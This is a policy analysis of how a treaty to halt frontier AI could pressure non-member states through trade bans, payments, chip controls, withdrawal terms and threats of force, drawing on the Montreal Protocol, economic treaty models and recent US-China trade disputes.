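South Korea is the best evidence that the trade bans brought outsiders in. Its factories made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching were much higher than the aid it could expect. But South Korea had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and a proposed ban on goods made with CFCs would have threatened its sales in the United States and Europe. It joined the treaty a year before the members abandoned that proposal, so the threat may have worked even though they never carried it out.

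Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol or receive the aid it offered developing countries. Taiwan still followed the timetable for developed countries and ended most of its CFC use by 1996, largely to avoid trade restrictions on its exports.

China and India responded more to money than to the import ban, which was already in force when both refused to join without adequate funding. At the 1990 London meeting, the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra compliance costs. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million for when China and India joined. The OECD considers the fund critical to bringing in these two countries, whose membership then gave almost everyone else a strong reason to join.

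Cheap substitutes made the protocol easier to accept. American industries had argued that no affordable alternatives to CFCs existed, and they relied on more than $128 billion of equipment that used the chemicals. But in October 1986, DuPont announced that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years if it had the right incentives. Many industries switched faster and more cheaply than they had predicted, and some electronics companies saved money by changing their production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

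The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, also had good reason to act alone. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. It estimated a benefit of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country cut its use. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any comparable estimate for a halt on frontier AI.

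The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the bans from those of the funding and other incentives. The individual cases suggest that the bans mattered most to countries that exported electronics, while money mattered most to large countries with big domestic markets. Because substitutes were cheap, modest bans and payments were enough. An AI treaty would lack that advantage. Members could still use existing models and develop specialised medical ones, but these would not replace a superintelligence for a government that wanted one.

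The protocol could also tolerate a fair amount of smuggling. The OECD cites an estimate that about 20,000 tonnes of CFCs were traded illegally each year in the 1990s, yet the ozone layer began to recover. An AI treaty, by contrast, could fail if smugglers supplied enough chips to a single project.

### Whether trade law allows such bans

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prohibit import and export bans and require members to treat one another equally, but they allow exceptions, including for measures that protect human life or national security. The OECD found that no country had formally challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by 1997, and the wide support for the treaty would have made a challenge awkward.

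Trade restrictions under an AI treaty would probably rely on the security exception in WTO rules. This lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels can decide whether such an emergency exists. The United States insists that each government must judge this for itself, and it took the same position when China challenged US chip controls in December 2022.

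Trade law is unlikely to stop a determined coalition, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Coalition members would have more reason to fear direct retaliation from the country they were trying to pressure.

### Barrett's tipping point and Nordhaus's tariff

The economist Scott Barrett has developed the main theory of how trade penalties affect treaties. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, because a penalty for breaking the rules achieves little if a country can avoid it by staying out.

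In the usual free-rider problem, each country does best by staying out, whatever the others do. A ban on trade between members and non-members can change this, because a country that joins loses its trade with non-members, while one that stays out loses its trade with members. Countries then prefer to stay out until the number of members passes a tipping point, after which they prefer to join.

A trade ban can also make the members' own efforts more effective. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) outline Barrett's 2016 model, in which production moves from members to non-members under free trade ("leakage"). A ban reduces leakage by closing members' markets to non-members' goods. The AI equivalent of leakage would be a company moving its researchers to a country outside the treaty and selling its services back to customers inside.

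Barrett doubts that strong trade restrictions would work for a broad climate treaty, because they may lack legitimacy and credibility, since members might not carry out a threat that is also costly to themselves. Barrett instead recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases. The same reasoning favours a narrow AI treaty, in which members restrict trade in chips and AI services rather than all goods. Members could justify these restrictions more easily and maintain them at lower cost, but outsiders could also endure them more easily.

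Penalties can also backfire. According to *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy*, they protect a country's companies from foreign competitors that don't follow the same rules, which makes it cheaper for the country to act alone. If it would now limit itself regardless of what others do, it can no longer credibly threaten to drop its limits unless they join. This seems less of a danger with AI, because even if the United States protected its companies from Chinese competition at home, it would still worry about China building a superintelligence first.

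In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus, another economist, estimated how large a penalty would have to be to bring outsiders in. Members of his proposed club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they imported from non-members. He simulated 15 regions with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions much was stable. A tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region at $25 a ton, but even 10 percent left many outside at $100.

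Nordhaus assumed that non-members would not retaliate, and he wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept such a ban. His results also suggest that the more a treaty requires of its members, the larger its penalties need to be. If a country's exports to members equalled 20 percent of its national income, a 10 percent tariff would cost it only about 2 percent of that income, even if its exporters absorbed the whole tariff. A government that expected AI to add several percentage points to annual growth would gladly accept that loss.

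### A worked example

Suppose ten equal states are considering a treaty. Each would give up 4 units of benefit by joining, and its restraint would give every state, including itself, 1 unit. If all ten joined, each would gain 10 and give up 4, so it would be 6 better off. But if only nine joined, the tenth would gain 9 and give up nothing. Each state would give up 3 more by joining than it would gain from its own restraint, so without a penalty nobody joins.

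Now suppose a state outside the treaty loses 0.6 in trade for each member, and joins once its total loss is greater than 3. Suppose also that one of the ten states is so large that it loses only 0.1 per member, perhaps because it has a big domestic market and can make most goods itself.

| States already in | Loss to an ordinary outsider | Loss to the large outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
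| 5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 0.9 |

An ordinary state does better by joining once more than five others have joined. Each new member then increases the pressure on the states still outside. The large state never joins, because it loses only 0.9 even when there are nine members.

The first few states to join need some protection, because each would lose 3 by joining while the trade penalty was still too weak to bring in others. A treaty that took effect only when seven states had ratified it would protect them. Each of the seven would then have six partners and would avoid a trade loss of 3.6 by being a member, which is more than the 3 it would lose by joining.

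Payments can lower the tipping point, as the Montreal Protocol's fund seems to have done. If existing members paid each new member 1.2, its net cost would fall from 3 to 1.8, and joining would be worthwhile if more than three others had joined. The large state would need a payment of more than 2.1 even if all nine others had joined. The nine could afford this, since the large state's restraint would bring them a combined benefit of 9.

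Trade penalties usually hurt the members too. A state that joined would lose trade with everyone still outside, so if each broken trade link meant a loss of 0.6 for each side, it would join only once more than seven others were in. If governments thought they were giving up 10 rather than 4, because they expected great advantages from superintelligence, even nine members could not impose a large enough loss on an ordinary outsider.

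Governments can also postpone the decision. In Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016), each government reconsiders in every period whether to join, and other countries' membership can speed up or delay its choice. In the example, each new member reduces the value of waiting by 0.6. But if each new member made outsiders feel safer, and they thought the remaining danger was small, they might decide that their own membership was unnecessary.

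### When both great powers press the rest

If the United States and China both joined, membership would be past the tipping point for most other countries from the start. Suppose trade with each of them mattered as much as trade with three ordinary members in the example. An outsider would lose 3.6 if both joined, enough to make it join too, but only 1.8 if just one did. Most countries would also give up relatively little by joining, since they have no frontier AI developers to shut down. The Netherlands and South Korea make things that both powers need, but neither supplier can make a complete AI chip by itself.

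A few governments might still refuse. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that pursue dangerous technology. Sanctions have badly hurt both, but North Korea has tested six nuclear weapons since 2006, and Iran enriched uranium for years despite sanctions and sabotage. A government that already has little foreign trade and believes its survival is at stake resembles the large state in the example, because further restrictions would hurt it little compared with what it would give up by joining.

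China also kept trading with North Korea throughout and accounts for more than 90 percent of North Korea's trade. It feared a collapse on its border more than it feared North Korea's weapons. If China regarded a superintelligence anywhere as a threat to itself, it would have more reason to enforce an embargo strictly.

Even a strict embargo would have to stop nearly all smuggling, because 2 percent of the chips estimated to have been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for a training run far above the draft's ceiling. But those smugglers operated in a market where nobody tracked most chips after sale. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, so a missing shipment of thousands would be much easier to notice.

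### When the United States presses China

The United States has been restricting China's access to AI chips since October 2022, long enough to show what such pressure can do. The first rules covered Nvidia's best chips, and Nvidia then designed slower versions for China. Washington restricted those in 2023, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

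The restrictions have limited China's computing capacity, because Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's and smugglers have made up only part of the shortfall. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

The restrictions have set back Chinese models much less. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 of the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers were still only six to seven months behind in late 2026. Denying a country chips seems to slow its developers but not to keep them far behind the frontier, at least while they can learn from someone else's models.

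The United States has also found it hard to maintain its restrictions. By May 2026 it had approved the export of almost 880,000 AI chips to China. If the sellers delivered them all, and they were on average as fast as an H100, their total computing power would equal that of all the AI chips Huawei was expected to make that year. The restrictions cost Nvidia sales, and its executives argued that the policy helped Huawei. Treaty members would face similar lobbying from their own companies.

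Beijing meanwhile tried to reduce its dependence on American chips. In September 2025, its internet regulator told large Chinese companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. China is preparing for a long embargo by turning down chips it could legally buy, which makes a future threat to cut off supplies less effective.

China also retaliated with its own export controls. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use all three. In April 2025, Beijing responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. Within weeks, a shortage of rare-earth magnets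 forced Ford to stop production at its Chicago factory for a week.

China went further that October, using a trade threat to get an American export restriction suspended. After the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, China announced that foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its new rules and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries, each for a year.

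Broader trade pressure has not worked much better. The United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent in April 2025, then cut them to 30 percent in May after China retaliated. Chinese exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but exporters found other customers, and China's total trade surplus reached a record of nearly $1.2 trillion.

The American chip controls do not fully test whether a treaty's penalties could bring China in, because the United States never offered to lift them if China limited its AI development. South Korea, by contrast, could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining. An embargo that China could end by joining the treaty might therefore achieve more, especially if Europe, Japan and South Korea also enforced it.

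China might respond better to an offer than to a threat. As a member, it could legally buy Nvidia's best chips and use them in monitored data centres to run existing models. China is short of compute, so this would be a real gain. The United States would have to accept that China, with more chips, could resume large training runs faster if the agreement collapsed. Inspectors would have to start work before the chips arrived, and deliveries could stop if China expelled them.

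### When other states press the United States

Other countries have tried to pressure the United States before, with poor results. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies. The agreement penalized countries that stayed out by letting members collect the missing tax from companies based there. The United States did not adopt the system, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the penalty. That June, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies, and most of the remaining countries accepted this in January 2026.

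The European Union had a similar experience in 2012, when it began to charge foreign airlines for the emissions of flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to pay and held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines to take part. The EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights before the end of the year.

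The members in these cases had large markets and a rule that applied equally to everyone, but they weren't willing to bear retaliation. A coalition against American AI would ask Washington to give up far more than tax revenue. Most of the countries best able to apply pressure, such as Taiwan and South Korea, also depend on the United States for their security.

China would make such a coalition considerably stronger, since its control of rare earths has already led the United States to reconsider an export rule. Its membership would also weaken the American argument that a halt would give China the lead. But the United States would probably see a Chinese-backed embargo as a hostile act, and American allies might leave the coalition rather than take part.

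Access to foreign markets may influence American companies more than it influences their government. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code to help AI developers comply with its AI law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The companies that signed accepted some European rules to make it easier to sell in Europe. They agreed to assess and reduce risks, but not to stop training more powerful models.

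## How long a partial treaty could hold against a state outside it

A partial treaty leaves out at least one state able to build frontier AI, so it can last only as long as its members tolerate that state's progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that an outsider would need about six months to reach today's frontier if the United States stopped alone, and a couple of years if China stopped too. These estimates don't include the time needed to get from the frontier to superintelligence, which they acknowledge is unclear.

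A partial treaty could delay superintelligence for much longer than it keeps its members ahead. Suppose American developers are three years from superintelligence and Chinese developers are seven months behind them. If the United States stopped and China kept up the American pace, superintelligence would arrive seven months later. But suppose Chinese developers moved at half that pace once they had nobody to copy. They would take 14 months to pass the point where the Americans stopped and about seven years to reach superintelligence, a delay of about four years. The United States would be behind for the last six of those seven years, and it might well abandon the treaty long before they ended.

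### How far behind China is

The broadest measure is Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests of AI capability. American developers made every model at its frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

Some of that range comes from the timing of releases. In July 2025, Alibaba released a model that scored 145.3 on the index, a level American developers had reached about four months earlier. That December, DeepSeek released a model that scored 144.6, while Google's best had reached 154.0 in November. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 9.4-point gap amounted to about eight months. China's lag had doubled in five months, mainly because American companies had released better models. For this reason, the blogger scaling01, in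 *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, recommends comparing smooth trend lines instead of individual models.

Two measurements from 2026 suggest a smaller gap, but neither compares the two countries across all abilities. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the comparison leaves out any closed Chinese model that is better. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that two Chinese models performed about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was closer to seven months in simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model must carry out a long plan by itself.

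A later test by the British institute and its American counterpart was less favorable to China. It measured how far AI models could get in exploiting 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than earlier open-weight models but fell far behind the leading American models. It suggests that distillation may explain the result. If so, ordinary tests probably understate how much Chinese developers would have to work out for themselves after an American halt.

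At the other extreme, according to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. That figure is a difference in scores and is a poor measure of the lead in time. The previous year's index used a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, and two models can please users almost equally while differing a lot on hard research problems.

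Seven months seems a reasonable estimate of China's current lag. It is close to MIRI's six months and ChinaTalk's six to seven.

The estimate of a couple of years for everyone else is less certain. Mistral, a French company, released a model in May 2025 that scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had passed that level only eight months earlier. Mistral's score has a wide margin of error, and a company that depends on American chips might struggle to keep up during a halt. But if France stayed outside a treaty between the United States and China, a French company might catch up with them in less than two years.

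### How better algorithms erode a limit on compute

Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on computing power each year. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of their peak speed, the 16 H100s that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored would need about five years to reach its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. (The drafters' own figure of two years assumes faster eight-bit arithmetic and 50 percent of peak speed.)

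If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a developer needs a twenty-seventh as much. A model that would have taken 16 chips about five years to train could then be matched on those chips in about 68 days.

Published estimates of the rate vary. The 2024 study behind the threefold figure, by Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months, which is a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction a year. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

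| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 16 H100s after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 33 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| Threefold | 20 months | 68 days | 8 days |
| Fourfold | 15 months | 29 days | 2 days |
| 5.3-fold | 11 months | 12 days | 11 hours |

The drafters chose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained with that much compute using current methods to be safe. The danger would come when a small run could match the largest ones. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that xAI used 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, 500 times the ceiling. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a run at the ceiling would match Grok 4 after 5.7 years, or after 4.5 years if it improves fourfold.

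Members could lower the limits to keep pace, but this would soon become impractical. After three years of threefold annual improvement, they would have to cut the permitted unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100 to keep the same protection, so inspectors would need to track single chips in private hands. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would immediately reduce the time 16 chips need from five years to about eight months.

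One reason to expect slower erosion is that small hidden clusters would gain less from algorithmic progress than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement appears only in very large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly.

The other reason is that the treaty would restrict research into more efficient training. If this slowed progress until the compute needed halved only every two years, then after three years, training on 16 chips would still take about 21 months. But a partial treaty restricts only its members' researchers. If a company outside it published a better method, anyone inside with 16 chips could use it. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to offset the members' advantage in chips. That is plausible for North Korea, which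 could not test many ideas at scale, but not for the United States or China, whose developers have found many of the improvements so far and have enough chips to find more.

### When a member would rather leave

MIRI expects members that discover a dangerous project outside the agreement to try to sabotage the project. If they still have their own chips and are not certain they can stop the project, they may abandon the agreement and join the race.

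A member's choice depends on what it fears and how likely the outsider is to succeed. Suppose a member government counts human extinction as a loss of 100 and a rival's control of superintelligence as a loss of 50. It thinks any superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of escaping control and killing everyone, and that a race would raise this to 40 percent because the competitors would hurry. It also thinks it would have a 60 percent chance of winning a race.

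If the government stays in the treaty and the outsider succeeds, the government's expected loss is 65 (30 plus 70 percent of 50). If it leaves and races, its expected loss is 52, with 40 from extinction and 12 from the chance that the rival wins and keeps control. Leaving is better only if the government thinks the outsider has more than an 80 percent chance of success, since 80 percent of 65 is 52.

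When a government should leave the treaty depends heavily on how likely it thinks losing control is. If it puts that risk at 5 percent without a race and 10 percent in one, it should leave once the outsider's chance of success passes about 53 percent. If it puts the risks at 90 and 95 percent, it should never leave, because joining the race would only make extinction more likely. A treaty is therefore most likely to hold among governments that joined because they thought nobody could control superintelligence. Governments that joined to avoid trade penalties or to please an ally would leave first.

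Formal models of AI races mostly leave out states that don't join an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two states that have both agreed to limits. Their agreement is more stable when breaking it first adds less to a state's chance of winning. If the two only verify each other's compliance, either can restart quickly but gains little by going first, because the other can restart just as quickly once it notices. Under a partial treaty, the outsider never stopped. Members can still threaten to resume, but the threat weakens as the outsider moves further past the point where they stopped.

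*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows what members might lose by waiting. In it, several teams can each give up speed for safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals the level of safety it chose. If the teams know one another's abilities, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Enmity is 1 when losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and lower when losing is less bad. With an enmity of 0.5, the winner's AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe if its lead is 0.3, and no chance if it has no lead.

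If the United States stopped alone and resumed after China caught up, it would have lost its lead, and in this model it would have done better never to stop. But the model leaves out what the United States might learn about safety during the pause, which is the main reason to pause. A halt that one side may have to abandon is worth attempting only if researchers can make enough progress on safety during it to make up for the lost lead.

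### What the exit terms would change

Article XV of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The discovery that a state outside the agreement was close to building superintelligence would surely qualify. But the member must give 12 months' notice, and during that year it must hand over or destroy all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, the remaining members may still use force against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

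These terms guard against a state that joins only to build up its chip industry, but they don't help a member that wants to leave because it fears a state outside the treaty. If China were seven months from overtaking the United States, an American government that gave notice would fall behind before the notice expired. By then it would also have no chips to compete with, so it would be better off breaking the treaty than leaving it lawfully.

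The terms would also be hard to apply to the two states that matter most. The United States would have to destroy most of the world's AI compute or export it to a place approved by the Executive Council, where the United States would have a veto. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures left out of the draft, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, or moving key data centres to third countries where others could seize them. Either would make it much harder for a member to cheat, but just as hard for that member to respond to a state outside the treaty.

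*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to a ceiling on training compute, while some weaker but still capable states remain outside. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the ceiling. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

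Finke's treaty would also let a member leave at four months' notice, and it would not require members to give up their chips. Finke bases the notice period on how quickly an outsider could become a threat. In his scenario, a state that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume training about when the outsider began its run. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no capable state remained outside the treaty.

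A four-month notice period for withdrawal is shorter than the twelve months in MIRI's proposal, but it is within the range of past arms treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months. Finke reports that 28 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

His terms suit a member threatened from outside, but they protect the other members less. If the United States left, the others would have four months to prepare for a state with most of the world's AI compute and every chip still in place. The fixed term creates a similar problem because, as Finke notes, developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last years preparing to restart. His main example limits compute but not research, so if research made training three times as efficient each year, after five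 years a permitted run could achieve what now takes 243 times as much compute.

A member might try to leave even if the treaty has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as one. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, which would be hard to argue if the treaty has whole articles about non-members.

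As a compromise, the treaty could let members relax the limits together. If they established that an outsider had carried out a training run above the ceiling, they could raise the ceiling for everyone without anyone leaving the treaty. The naval treaty of 1936 had a clause of this kind. Such a clause would keep inspectors at work and spare members from racing one another in secret. But it would also let any capable outsider end the halt by training above the ceiling, so drafters would probably want to require members to try sanctions and sabotage first.

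### Force against a state outside the treaty

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets out what members may do to a state that appears to be building superintelligence. Members would normally start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include launching cyberattacks on a training project, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

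A member would need credible evidence to act, but not the Executive Council's permission. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the operation to seize territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

Like the coalition plan, the draft relies on the right of self-defence. It argues that superintelligence could arrive so quickly, and do so much harm, that states may have to act before any attack. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state can strike first if an armed attack is imminent. But the classic test, from an American–British dispute over a ship in 1837, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A strike on a data centre that might produce a dangerous system next year would not meet that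 test.

The closest precedent also goes against the drafters. In June 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. An AI treaty could not exempt its members from the Charter's limits on force, because Article 103 puts their Charter duties above those under any other treaty.

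Supporters could reply that self-defence law assumes the victim survives the first attack, and that a victim of superintelligence may not. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but most governments have not accepted it. Legal objections have not stopped determined states, however. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, and Israel also destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007.

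None of these targets had nuclear weapons. North Korea has had them since at least 2006, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites in that time. Attacking a nuclear-armed state does not always lead to nuclear war. Ukraine destroyed Russian long-range bombers in June 2025 without a nuclear response, but the two countries were already at war, and Ukraine was fighting for its survival. A government at peace would need a very strong reason to bomb China's data centres, let alone America's.

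Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence built outside the agreement would be about as bad as a nuclear war. In that case, an attack makes sense only if it lowers the chance of superintelligence by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war. Suppose bombing would reduce China's chance of success only from 50 to 40 percent, because China could rebuild underground. The attack would then make sense only if it raised the chance of nuclear war by less than 10 percentage points. Leaders who thought superintelligence meant certain extinction would accept a higher risk. But China would have to believe that they held this view, and members that had kept large AI programmes running until recently would have trouble convincing it.

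Members are more likely to use cyberattacks because they carry less risk of nuclear war, but such attacks are also less likely to stop a great power for long. A state with many data centres can move a damaged project elsewhere, and it can retaliate against the members' own computers.

A state outside the treaty might also try to reassure the members. *Demonstrating Restraint* models this as a game between a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and a rival that could attack first. The rival does not know whether the leading state would use its advantage against others. The leading state can signal restraint, but the signal will convince the rival only if a state with hostile plans would lose too much by sending it. Unlike a speech, opening data centres to foreign inspectors might meet this condition. A convincing signal would reassure members worried about domination, but those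 worried that the outsider would lose control of its AI would be just as afraid of a well-meaning government.

### Four possible memberships

The compute shares in the table below come from the customs-based estimate for October 2026. Only the first row treats all other states' compute as outside the treaty.

| Great powers in the treaty | AI compute outside | When an outsider reaches today's frontier | Threat of force against the strongest outsider |
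|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Up to 18% | In about two years, or possibly less than one | Credible against most states |
| United States only | At least 10% | In about 7 to 14 months (China) | Barely credible |
| China only | At least 72% | Already there (United States) | Barely credible |
| Neither | At least 82% | Already there (United States) | Not credible |

A treaty that included neither the United States nor China could last a long time because it would require so little of its members, but it would hardly delay superintelligence. Even if its members managed to withhold hardware from them, the chips already in the two countries would keep working for years.

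If China joined and the United States did not, the leading developers would carry on as before. They might be a little more careful, since in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model a developer with a longer lead can take more safety precautions. China would fall about another year behind for each year it stayed in the treaty, which would make leaving more tempting but less useful. Beijing would probably foresee this and either not join or leave early, while it could still catch up.

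A treaty with the United States but not China would remove the current leaders and most of the world's AI compute from the race. It could delay superintelligence considerably if Chinese developers depend heavily on American work. But China already has enough chips for training runs far above the draft's ceiling, and members could not credibly threaten to bomb those chips. Pressure to resume would build in Washington as China approached the frontier, probably within a year. The United States could not leave in time under MIRI's exit terms, but it could under Finke's if it gave notice at least four months before China caught up.

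If both powers joined, the remaining developers would be weaker and easier to pressure. American companies own some of the 18 percent of compute that lies outside the two countries, so the treaty could cover part of it even if the host states did not join. Russia and India would be harder to pressure because both have nuclear weapons, but neither is close to the frontier today. The main threat to the treaty would then be better algorithms. If research continued freely in even a few countries outside the treaty, a halt might hold for some years but would become steadily harder to police. A halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues have in mind, would require research restrictions almost everywhere.
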